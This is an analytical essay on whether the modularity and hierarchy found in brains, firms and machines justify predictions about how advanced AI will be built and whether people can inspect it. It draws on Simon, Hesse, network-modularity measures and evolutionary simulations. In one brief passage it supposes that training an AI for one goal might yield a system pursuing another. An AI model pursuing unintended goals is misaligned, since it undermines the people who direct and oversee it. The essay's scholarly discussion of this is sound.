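# Do shared structural features of complex systems justify analogical predictions about advanced AI?

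## The argument and the terms it uses

Arguments by analogy about artificial intelligence start from a complex system that people can already study, such as a brain, a company or an aircraft, and draw conclusions about AI systems that nobody has built yet. These arguments rely mainly on two properties. Many complex systems are modular, which roughly means that they consist of parts that work largely on their own. Many are also hierarchical, which can mean that the parts contain smaller parts or that some parts direct others. Some writers use these properties to predict how advanced AI (here, AI systems more capable than any now available) will be built, how it will behave and how fast it will improve.

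### A specimen argument

The argument below is a composite. Its steps usually appear separately, and few writers would sign all four.

1. Brains, firms and complex machines are modular and hierarchical.
2. They became capable by adding parts and combining them.
3. Therefore advanced AI will be modular and hierarchical.
4. Therefore advanced AI will improve gradually, and people will be able to inspect it part by part.

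The argument contains two inferences. The inference to structure runs from other systems to the make-up of AI (steps 1 and 2 to step 3). The inference to behaviour runs from the make-up of AI to what AI will do and what people can do with it (step 3 to step 4). Either can fail while the other holds. If developers got better AI by training slightly larger networks every few months, progress might be gradual even though the AI wasn't modular. A modular system might improve suddenly if one new part made all the old parts much more useful.

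Textbooks present the first step as common knowledge. In the section *Modularity* of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth write that modularity appears in the structure of the brain, at the foundation of computer science and in any large organisation. They add that complex problems and systems require some hierarchical organisation. If "require" is meant strictly, step 3 follows with hardly any need for analogy, but they explain the claim only briefly and do not prove it.

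Biologists have proposed a mechanism for step 2. *Life's building blocks*, a review of modularity in living things, describes how new functions can evolve when existing modules change or recombine without disturbing the rest of the organism. It says this flexibility "may have been" a key factor in the diversity of life. Modularity similarly lets engineers upgrade, add or remove parts of a product, or reuse them in a new one. These examples show that modular systems can grow by adding and combining parts, but not that brains and firms mostly became capable this way, which is a further historical claim.

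Salatiello (2026) makes a recent version of the inference to structure in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. He surveys neuroscience, evolutionary biology, engineering and AI, finds modularity in all of them, and concludes that it is a basic computational principle that might serve as a core design principle for future AI. To turn this recommendation into the forecast in step 3, one must add that developers will discover the better design and adopt it, and Salatiello himself complains that mainstream AI research undervalues modularity. He also discusses the rival view that hand-built structure hinders progress and that progress comes from larger models and more data.

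### The form of an analogical argument

Philosophers call the system one reasons from the source and the system one reasons about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument: the source is similar to the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The premises never guarantee the conclusion, and how strongly they support it varies greatly. Engineers have used a very strong analogy to predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, since the same equations govern both. Thomas Reid used a very weak one in 1785, when he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

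"Plausible" also has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that an analogy makes its conclusion more probable, or only that the analogy shows an idea deserves investigation. The specimen, which states flatly what AI "will" be like, needs the first meaning, because a regulator who relied on inspecting AI part by part would want to know how likely the inspection is to work. Much of what its defenders can offer may show only that the idea deserves investigation.

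The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogical arguments in a table with two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Relations across the table are similarities and differences. Relations down a column hold within one system, and in a scientific argument they are typically causal, with one feature producing another. John Maynard Keynes had earlier named some of the table's contents. The accepted similarities form the positive analogy, and the accepted differences form the negative analogy. Features that are known in the source but not yet settled for the target form the neutral analogy, and the argument's conclusion always comes from this group. The table looks like this for the specimen.

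| | Source: brains, firms, machines | Target: advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** | Very many interacting parts | Very many interacting parts |
| | A wide range of tasks | A wide range of tasks |
| | Limited energy and materials | Limited energy and computing power |
| **Negative analogy** | Evolution, managers or engineers shaped the parts | Training adjusts the whole network together, if present methods last |
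| | In brains, long connections cost energy and space | Artificial networks usually carry no such cost |
| **Neutral analogy** | Modular and hierarchical | Modular and hierarchical? |
| | Grew by adding and combining parts | Will improve gradually? |
| | Open to inspection part by part (machines, mostly) | Open to inspection part by part? |

Astronomers had observed the planets that Reid wrote about, but nobody has observed advanced AI, so even the "accepted" entries in the right-hand column are assumptions or extrapolations from today's AI.

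The last row also has a problem in its left-hand column. People can take an engine apart and test its pieces, but the brain, the favourite source in this literature, has been hard to study this way for more than a century. If brains are modular and still hard to inspect part by part, they count against the inference to behaviour, even though they support the inference to structure.

Reading down the columns shows possible causal relations that a list of similarities leaves out. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, simulated the evolution of networks and found that they became modular and hierarchical when each connection carried a cost. Without the cost they did not become hierarchical, even on a hierarchical task. So costly connections may cause modular structure in the left column, but the right column has no such cost. A known difference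 like this is a disanalogy, and it is critical if the inference depends on the feature that differs. Whether this one is critical depends on what else can produce modules. Biologists have proposed other causes, including environments that keep changing in some respects and stay the same in others, and an AI system might well encounter those.

### Two kinds of modularity

"Modular" has at least two meanings, and the specimen gets some of its appeal from sliding between them.

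Structural modularity concerns the wiring. A network has it when it divides into groups whose members have many connections to each other and few to the rest. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, observes that merely counting the connections between groups is a poor test, because one can bring the count to zero by putting everything in a single group. What matters is whether there are fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. His measure, Q, is therefore the number of connections inside the groups minus the number one would expect if the connections fell at random, scaled by the total. For a division into two groups the formula is

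Q = (1/4m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) sᵢsⱼ

Here m is the total number of connections. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. kᵢ is the number of connections node i has, so kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number expected between i and j by chance. sᵢ is +1 for nodes in one group and −1 for nodes in the other, so the sum adds the terms for pairs in the same group and subtracts the terms for pairs in different groups.

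For example, six nodes can form two triangles joined by a single connection. Six of the seven connections then lie inside a triangle, while the number expected by chance is half of the seven, or 3.5. Dividing the surplus of 2.5 by seven gives Q = 5/14, or about 0.36. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. If every node is instead connected to every other, the same two groups no longer correspond to anything in the wiring. Only six of the fifteen connections lie inside a group, against an expected 7.5, and Q falls to −0.1.

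By this measure, the layers of a plain layered neural network are not modules, because the units in a layer connect only to units in other layers. For example, if three nodes in one layer each connect to all three nodes in the next, Q for the division into layers is −0.5. Salatiello defines modules much as above, by strong internal and weak external connection, yet he counts nearly all modern AI as modular because deep neural networks consist of stacked layers. Layers are modules in a programmer's sense, as separate steps of a computation. That sense is legitimate, but it differs from the one in which he goes on to call the brain modular.

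A system is functionally modular when different tasks depend on separable parts, so that damage to one part impairs one task but spares others. Neurologists look for functional modularity in patients with brain injuries. AI researchers can look for it by ablation, disabling or replacing part of a network to see which abilities suffer. Functional modularity comes in degrees, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reserves the word "modular" for systems with very pronounced specialisation.

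Brain imaging studies usually use "functional module" in another sense, to mean a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together. According to *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework for brain network exploratory analysis* (2021), such sets spread across the whole brain, while structural modules tend to be compact. Correlated activity does not show that damage to one set would spare the tasks of another. Below, "functional modularity" always refers to separable tasks.

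A network can be divided into densely connected groups of neurons without each group specialising in a different task. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman used small networks to test how closely this structure and specialisation are related. Each network had two groups of 100 artificial neurons, with dense connections inside each group and an adjustable number between them. Each group received its own handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

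The researchers then measured specialisation in three ways. One was to retrain only a group's output and test how well it could name each digit. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, almost the maximum of 0.5. On the third, it stayed low until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, the groups could show little or no specialisation. That value is close to the score of the two triangles, though scores from networks of such different sizes are only loosely comparable.

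Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), used groups of 25 neurons and added an ablation test. Specialisation was still weak at values of Q above 0.4. It appeared more readily when the networks had few neurons or connections to spare, and when the two halves of the task were largely unrelated. These toy networks show that modular wiring can occur without specialised function, but not how often this happens in a brain or a large AI system.

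The reverse is also possible. Suppose everyone in an office of six talks to everyone else, which gives the fully connected network with Q = −0.1. Three of them do payroll and three do sales. If the payroll staff fall ill, nobody gets paid, but sales continue. A chart of who talks to whom would not show that sales can continue without payroll.

Whether step 4 follows from step 3 depends on the definition of modularity. Poole and Mackworth define it as the extent to which a system decomposes into interacting modules "that can be understood separately". On that definition, a modular system can be inspected part by part by definition, so the argument depends on whether anyone has shown that advanced AI will be modular in this strong sense. On the structural definition, step 3 is easier to support, but step 4 does not follow from it. Someone who uses evidence about wiring to establish step 3,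 and then the textbook definition to reach step 4, has switched between two meanings of "modular".

### Two kinds of hierarchy

"Hierarchy" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean nesting or command. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) used the word for nesting, where a system's subsystems have subsystems of their own, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses to treat as elementary. For example, cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, and a book has chapters, sections and sentences. He distinguished this from command, which he called formal hierarchy, where each unit has a boss who answers to the boss of the unit above.

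Nesting without command is common, as with the paragraphs in a chapter. Command with almost no nesting is also fairly common, as when one dispatcher directs forty drivers who aren't divided into teams. Simon would call that arrangement flat. He used the same word for a diamond, which is a hierarchy by his definition even though there is no limit to the number of atoms at the level directly below the crystal. He also noted that even in firms the chain of command exists only on paper, and that real organisations have many other relations between their parts.

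Modules also do not have to be nested. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls a system flat if it has no organisational structure, modular if it has parts that can be understood on their own, and hierarchical only if those parts divide again in the same way. The system of two triangles is modular but not hierarchical, because neither triangle divides into smaller modules.

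The same textbook passage shows how easily the two kinds of hierarchy are confused. It defines hierarchy as nesting, but it explains why large organisations are hierarchical by appealing to command, since the people at the top would otherwise be overwhelmed by detail. That may be a good explanation for firms, but it doesn't obviously apply to tissues, or to a neural network in which nothing corresponds to a person at the top. The single entry "hierarchical" for brains, firms and machines in Hesse's table may therefore stand for different features with different causes, and a reader needs to know which one an author means before applying it to AI.

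### Why anyone argues this way

Advanced AI cannot be observed yet, and some decisions about safety and regulation must be made before it can be. Waiting to observe it might otherwise be preferable, because analogical predictions can go wrong in so many ways.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Archaeologists could not watch the ancient Moche potters of Peru at work, so they turned to living Peruvian potters to explain the odd marks on the necks of Moche pots. The living potters mark their pots to tell them apart after firing them in a shared kiln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as a case where analogy may be the only way to find an answer.

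Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them), calls this the problem of epistemic access and distinguishes three strategies for getting around it. The first, which she calls tinkering, is to experiment on current systems, see how they fail, and hope that the findings carry over to more capable ones. Most of what is called AI safety research belongs here. The second is idealisation, in which researchers start with a theory of perfect reasoning, such as decision theory, and work out how an agent would behave as it came closer to the ideal. The third is to study intelligence "in the wild", in the living things and societies that already display it. An example is the argument that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that pursue many other goals, so training an AI system for one goal might likewise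 produce a system that pursues another.

The specimen belongs mainly to the study of intelligence in the wild, with engineered machines as an extra source. Tinkering involves the same kind of inference, because testing today's AI to learn about its successors also means reasoning from a source to a target, but from a much closer source. Idealisation avoids the worry about inferring from source to target but raises another, since no physical system is ideal and it is hard to tell how far a real one will fall short.

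Studying natural intelligence helps us understand AI only if different kinds of intelligent systems have something in common. Ammann provisionally assumes that they do. She needs only principles that hold to a fair extent whatever the system is made of, not perfect parallels, and she treats an analogy as the start of an inquiry that has to end in experiment or formal theory.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views about intelligence in AI research. At one end, intelligence is a single universal capacity measurable in any system, and at the other, it is a collection of capacities that depend on context and have no common measure. The paper finds that researchers rarely state their position, although it affects how they interpret evidence. The pluralist view allows that brains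 and AI may share an architecture, but makes it riskier to assume that an architecture that serves one kind of intelligence will serve another.

### Four answers

Writers give four answers to whether inferences like those in the specimen are sound. Some hold that complex systems share a structure because the same pressures produce it everywhere, as Simon argued with a theory of how such systems evolve, and that AI will come under those pressures too. Sceptics reply that the resemblance is superficial because it rests on words loose enough to fit almost anything with parts. Others accept the inference only where somebody has shown a shared cause, meaning a process or constraint that produces the feature in the source and also acts on the target. Hesse's requirement that the relations down the columns be causal fits this view. A fourth group would pool the sources, on the principle that brains,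 firms and machines can together support a conclusion if they agree, even though each alone is a poor guide to AI.

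## The case that the same structure arises for the same reasons

Forecasters who predict AI's structure from that of brains and firms rely on a claim about how complex systems form. If almost any process that builds a complex system works better when it builds from semi-independent parts, then we can expect a complex AI to have such parts even if it doesn't resemble a brain in detail. Simon made the classic version of this argument in 1962. Biologists have since tested related ideas by simulating evolution, and their results support a narrower version of the argument.

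### The two watchmakers

Simon made the argument with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

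The size of Hora's advantage depends on p, the probability that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding one part. Each part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each new try the watchmaker has to rebuild everything that came before it. If Sₙ is the expected number of steps needed to assemble n parts in a row, then

Sₙ = (Sₙ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − p), with S₀ = 0,

which works out to

Sₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

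If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus needs an average of 2,316,257 steps to put together his 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten. Each watch requires 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,174 steps, so Tempus is nearly 2,000 times slower.

Simon got his own figure of 4,000 by multiplying three ratios: Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against five), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of "The Architecture of Complexity"*, teaching notes for an MIT course on computer systems, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong. Each ratio is correct, but Simon used the work lost per interruption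 where he needed the work lost per completed assembly. He effectively counted five parts of work for every attempt Hora makes, although nine in ten of those attempts succeed and take the full ten. This error roughly halves Hora's estimated labour and so doubles his estimated advantage.

The factor of two hardly matters to the argument. The interruption rate matters a great deal, as the same formula shows when p changes.

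| Chance of interruption per step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time as a multiple of Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | about 1,970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,107 | 1,111 | 1.0 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |

If the phone never rings, Tempus is faster, because Hora's subassemblies require 110 extra joins, an increase of 11%. Those subassemblies limit how much work Hora loses when he is interrupted. The parable therefore gives a reason to expect modules only where something keeps destroying unfinished work.

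Simon thought that in nature, molecules drift together and then apart again unless they happen to form something stable, which can then become part of something larger without a designer. How long a complex form takes to evolve therefore depends on how many stable intermediate forms lie on the way to it. Simon warned against taking his numbers seriously, although he believed his assumptions understated the advantage of hierarchy, by which he meant nesting. He concluded that most of the complex systems we see in nature are hierarchies because hierarchies are the ones that had time to evolve.

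Simon extended the argument to problem solving, which brings it closer to AI, since training an AI system is a search for a network that works. In his example, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, he needs only about 500. Like the stable subassemblies used by Simon's watchmaker Hora, the clicks let the burglar keep what he has already got right.

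### Near-decomposability

Simon also described how systems built in this way behave. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example was an insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Two rooms with two cubicles each are enough to show the mathematics.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the temperatures of the cubicles in room A, and b₁ and b₂ those in room B. Suppose that for each degree of difference, heat flow changes a cubicle's temperature by 1 degree per hour if the other cubicle is in the same room and by only 0.01 degrees per hour if it is in the other room. Then

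da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁) + 0.01(b₂ − a₁)

and the other three temperatures follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for a₂ from the one for a₁ shows that the difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per hour, so it halves about every 21 minutes. Averaging the two equations shows that the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at a rate of only 0.04 per hour, so it takes about 17 hours to halve.

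If room A's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees and room B's at 16 and 10, then after three hours both cubicles in A are at about 24.3 degrees and both in B are at about 13.7. The temperature has evened out within each room, but the rooms have barely begun to affect each other. After four days the whole building is at about 19 degrees, and the rooms differ by less than 0.3 degrees.

In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the other. In the long run, each room responds only to the other's average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours. Simon reported a proof that all nearly decomposable systems of this kind have both properties, at least approximately. An inspector of AI would want these properties too, because someone studying one part of such a system would not need to follow the details of all the others.

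Dividing the building into rooms helps predict its temperature only if the links between rooms are weak. If the walls were as thin as the partitions, with 1 in place of 0.01, every temperature difference in the building would shrink at the same rate of 4 per hour. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he argued that such systems are common in nature because their parts run out of capacity for strong interaction. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms use up their capacity for strong bonds when they form a water molecule, so water molecules can attract each other and dissolved salts only weakly. People can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many others they can work with closely. A unit in an artificial neural network doesn't obviously have such a limit, since it can take input from every unit in the layer before it.

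### What simulated evolution shows

Simulations can come closer to showing that a particular pressure causes modules than a parable or a list of examples can, because researchers can switch one pressure on or off and leave everything else alone. They start with a population of random networks, score each network on a task, and make more copies of the better ones, with random mutations. They repeat the scoring and copying for thousands of generations.

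In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits, which turn a string of ones and zeros into an answer. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes the experiment in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019). When the goal stayed the same, the circuits evolved into a tangle without modules. When Kashtan and Alon changed the goal every 20 generations but built each new goal from mostly the same subgoals, the circuits became modular. They also reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal.

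In one task from this line of research, a network receives input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and has to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right. Later it has to report whether there is an object on either side. A network with separate detectors for left and right can keep both and change only how it combines their outputs, while a network without separate detectors may have to change throughout.

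Without changing goals, modules fail to appear. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) note in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that when the goal stayed the same, even networks that started out modular soon evolved connections that made them less modular and better at their task.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. In one condition, selection favoured only accuracy. In the other, it also favoured shorter connections, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time. The median modularity score Q was 0.42 with the connection penalty and 0.18 without it.

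The researchers also checked whether the groups did different jobs. In 39% of the runs with a connection cost, the final network contained one node that answered the left-hand question perfectly and another that answered the right-hand question perfectly. No run without the cost produced such a pair. When the task changed from "left and right" to "left or right", networks that had evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When it changed the other way, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

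To find out why accuracy alone didn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, including some with high connection costs and low modularity. Selection for accuracy alone therefore did not favor modular networks, but adding selection for low connection cost did. Making mutations delete connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect. The researchers also tried a task that does not divide into parts, reporting whether any four pixels are on. The connection cost increased modularity even there, though less than on tasks that do divide.

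Mengistu and colleagues extended the method to hierarchy, again in the sense of nesting. The task was to combine eight inputs in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and combine those into one answer. Networks were scored only on the final answer, so they could reach it in any way. Networks evolved with a connection cost usually solved the small problems first and built the answer from them. Those evolved without it tended to process all eight inputs together as a single block.

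Modular networks also tended to be hierarchical, so the hierarchy might have been a by-product of modularity. To test this, the researchers ran a third condition that kept the connection cost but penalised modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved for accuracy alone, yet they were more hierarchical, solved more of the subproblems and adapted faster to a new task. So a connection cost can produce hierarchy without strong modularity.

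Mengistu and colleagues also generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolution or a task. The networks with few connections already tended to be hierarchical, which gives a simpler explanation of the result. The researchers accept that sparsity, meaning having few connections, might explain some or even all of the faster adaptation. The argument therefore applies more widely, because any pressure that keeps connections few would favour hierarchy. But finding hierarchy in a sparse network is also weaker evidence that the network needed it.

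The three studies show that changing goals and connection costs can each produce the structure in small networks, but not that either always will. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a simulation of hosts and parasites in which the target kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or in a variant where only half of the target genes took part in the contest.

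Whether modularity arises also depends on how networks change. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, goals with separable parts lead to modular networks if mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number, but not if they add a random number to it. Multiplication changes a weak connection very little, so connections near zero tend to stay there and the gaps between modules survive. Addition changes weak and strong connections equally, so it keeps filling the gaps.

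There is less evidence from living things. Parter and colleagues reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, as the theory of changing goals predicts. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned that finding. Clune and colleagues add that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the way the theory requires, or whether they change often enough. The evidence for connection costs is stronger, at least for brains, because several studies suggest that nervous systems keep their total wiring short.

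### From evolution to a general principle

Wentworth draws a general rule from Kashtan and Alon's work: modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. A new habitat may change what animals eat without changing how they breathe, so they have separate lungs and digestive tracts. By contrast, the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, has done almost exactly the same job throughout its history, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. The rule predicts where modules will be missing as well as where they will appear, so it is more informative than the observation that most complex systems have parts. Wentworth says that his evidence from nature is qualitative.

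Wentworth's post is about biology, but its reasoning uses nothing specific to living things. It needs a process that keeps whatever performs well, and demands that vary independently of each other. If the demands on advanced AI vary in this way, and if training or competition between developers keeps what performs well, the same reasoning predicts modular AI. But in Wentworth's account, optimisation alone does not produce modules. He starts from the observation that artificial evolution normally produces a mess, and asks what nature does differently.

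Bryson (2010) argues in *Structuring Intelligence* that evolution, an animal developing from an embryo and a human programmer all have to find something that works among an enormous number of possibilities, and that structure reduces the number they have to consider. She built a software agent that attended to one part of its hierarchy at a time. She reports that it did better than an agent that considered everything at once, even though it ignored useful options, because it was so much easier to design and adjust. This is a good reason for people to build modular programs. It is a reason to expect training to produce modular networks only if modular networks are also easier to adjust through training. Bryson's agent does not show whether they are, because she designed its structure herself.

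Salatiello makes the most general claim, that modularity is a basic principle of both natural and artificial intelligence. He surveys the fields where modularity appears, and also argues from the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about learning. He takes this to imply that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every problem, and concludes that a capable system should consist of specialists. However, the theorem concerns performance over all possible problems, and the problems that AI will meet may have enough in common for one general learner to handle them well.

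He has a better argument in a result by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues about functions made from smaller functions. Suppose a quantity depends on eight inputs only through a tree that combines them two at a time. To approximate it with an error of at most ε, a network with a single hidden layer needs a number of units that grows like ε^(−8/m), where m measures how smooth the function is. For a deep network whose layers match the tree, the number grows like 7ε^(−2/m). With ε = 0.1 and m = 2, and leaving out constant factors, that is 10,000 units against 70. This advantage is the same whether evolution, a programmer or a training algorithm found the network, so it could be the kind of shared cause the argument needs. But the advantage is for networks with many layers, which need not be modular in either structure or function.

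The survey is more convincing about how widespread modularity is than about what causes it. Salatiello lists the proposed benefits of modularity in each field, and they have little in common. In evolutionary biology it makes organisms adaptable, in neuroscience it saves energy, and in engineering it lets people swap and reuse components. Energy-saving modules in a brain and replaceable modules in a car could exist for unrelated reasons, in which case neither would tell us much about AI. Anyone arguing that the same structure arises for the same reasons has to pick one of these reasons and show that it also applies to AI.

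### Does gradient descent face the same pressures?

Developers train almost all current AI by gradient descent. They give a network a batch of examples and measure its error. For every weight (the strength of a connection), they calculate whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly at once and repeat the process with the next batch. Any of the causes described so far (interruptions, changing goals and the resources that wiring uses) might also operate during gradient descent.

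Interruptions are the least promising of these reasons. A network is complete from the start of training, although it performs badly, so an interruption can't make it fall apart like an unfinished watch. If a computer fails, the developers resume from the last saved copy, whether or not the network is modular. Gradient descent therefore belongs in the bottom row of the watchmakers' table, where subassemblies only add work. It also has something like the clicks of Simon's defective safe, because it calculates which direction of change would help for each weight. This signal is weaker than a click, since the best direction for one weight can change when the others move, but it lets the search progress without any finished parts to build on.

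Defenders can reply that training has interruptions of another kind. A network that learns one task and then a second often loses the first skill, because the new training changes weights that the old skill depended on. Salatiello points out that this cannot happen if each task has its own weights and developers train those weights only on that task. Modules then protect finished work, much as they do for Hora. This is a good reply for AI that has to keep learning new tasks one after another, but developers who can mix old and new examples in the same training run can limit the loss without modules.

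Changing goals have a closer counterpart in training. A language model's formal goal, to predict the next piece of text, stays the same for most of its training, but one batch may contain contracts and the next computer code, and some skills help with both. Modularity can also arise without alternating demands. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes a route to it in which one set of genes must produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, while the overall goal stays fixed. Training one network on many tasks looks similar. Salatiello cites studies which found that such training promotes modularity in networks that recognise images and in recurrent networks, which process their inputs in sequence. He suggests that Kashtan and Alon's results may explain why.

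Two differences give some reason to doubt that the biological results will carry over unchanged to neural networks. First, Kashtan and Alon's circuits had 20 generations to adapt to each goal before it changed. In ordinary training, the batch changes at every step and each batch contains a mixture of tasks, so the network may in effect be trained toward one stable goal, the average of them all. The simulated circuits did not become modular when their goal was stable. Second, gradient descent adds its corrections to the weights, and additive mutations failed to produce modules even when the goals were modular. This second comparison is loose, because mutations are random and gradient descent's corrections are not.

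The other difficulty is that networks do not always reuse their modules. Kashtan and Alon's circuits benefited because they could use an old part for a new purpose. Salatiello describes work by Csordás and colleagues (2020), who found subnetworks that performed particular subtasks, but the networks did not reuse them when the same rule came up in a new combination. Such a network has specialised parts but still has to learn the same thing more than once. Large language models may differ. Salatiello also cites research that found components these models reuse across similar tasks, especially in the larger models.

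Ordinary training includes no penalty for wiring. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, but this penalises strong connections rather than the number or length of connections. Clune and colleagues found many accurate networks without modules, and many of the accurate networks that gradient descent can reach may also lack them. If so, training for low error does not by itself favour a modular network.

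Researchers can add the missing penalty for long connections. Salatiello lists several studies in which a preference for short connections made artificial networks modular, beginning with one by Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan in 1992. The networks divided tasks into subtasks or became less prone to forgetting. These studies show that gradient descent, like evolution, can produce modules under the right pressure. However, Clune and colleagues mention that a later researcher could not reproduce Jacobs and Jordan's effect with other learning algorithms. The results also support a forecast about advanced AI only if developers will have some reason to add such a penalty.

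AI systems and brains may share a cause for their similar structure, and the best candidate so far is the cost of computation. Developers can save much of the money they spend on computation by using only part of a network for each input. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component sends each piece of text to only a few of them. According to Salatiello, an early version of this design increased the capacity of language models a thousandfold with only a modest rise in computing cost, and a later version, which used a single expert for each piece of text, made training seven times faster. Leading models have increasingly adopted the design. Scarcity of energy and materials has plausibly shaped brains in a similar way.

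In this case the pressure acts on the developers. They divide the network into experts before training begins, and gradient descent then determines what each expert does. The saving does not require one expert to learn law and another chemistry. Salatiello notes that the sharpest form of modularity, in which each module is either fully on or fully off, is hard to train by gradient descent. A small change to a weight cannot turn a module partly on, so developers need special techniques. When researchers build modular networks without knowing how the task divides, the modules often do not specialise at all.

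So the argument from shared causes is stronger for whole AI products than for the weights inside a trained network. Engineers assemble products over many years, they lose work when a change in one place breaks something elsewhere, and customers keep asking for new combinations of old abilities. These conditions are close to those of the watchmakers and of Kashtan and Alon's circuits. Many AI products already combine a language model with separate tools for search, memory and calculation. In Saltzer's precedents from computing, early file systems and computer networks had flat lists of names, and engineers introduced hierarchies later. A defender of the argument could say that today's large neural networks are at the same early stage.

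Saltzer's explanation of network names complicates that reply. The designers of the naming system used a hierarchy because no central office could have named every computer in the world, so the office handed out blocks of names and let others assign the rest. They needed a way to delegate, whereas the watchmakers needed stable subassemblies because they were interrupted. An AI company might likewise divide its products into parts so that separate teams can work on them, while the neural network at the centre remains undivided.

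## The case that the resemblance is superficial

Sceptics argue that most people who compare AI to brains or firms rely on the resemblance without looking for a shared cause. They also argue that the feature AI shares with brains may have little to do with what makes brains capable, and that the differences may matter more than the similarities. They suspect that people choose whichever comparison supports the conclusion they already hold.

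### The wrong feature

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who often warns about the dangers of AI, criticised the hope that artificial neural networks would become intelligent because they resemble the brain. He asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain, which also consists of neurons working in parallel. This feature therefore can't explain why people are so much more intelligent than worms. Perhaps brains perform well because natural selection shaped them over a long time, and consist of neurons only because evolution had no better material.

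The earthworm example shows that neurons are not enough for intelligence, but they could still matter. A racing car needs wheels to move, even though a wheelbarrow has them too and they don't explain the car's speed. Modularity could likewise be necessary for a capable system even though many modular systems are not capable at all.

Yudkowsky compared the hope for neural networks to the reasoning of inventors who built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs. The Wright brothers also looked at birds, but they didn't need to mention birds to explain why their aircraft stayed up: its wings pushed air downwards as it moved forward. Yudkowsky said that anyone who expects a computer to become intelligent once it performs as many operations per second as a brain should likewise be able to explain why that number is enough without pointing to the brain.

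The specimen argument fails this test, because its only reason to expect modular AI is that brains, firms and machines are modular. Wentworth's version passes, because one can state his rule about independently varying demands without mentioning any animal. The rule may still be false of AI, but researchers can check it by studying how developers train these systems.

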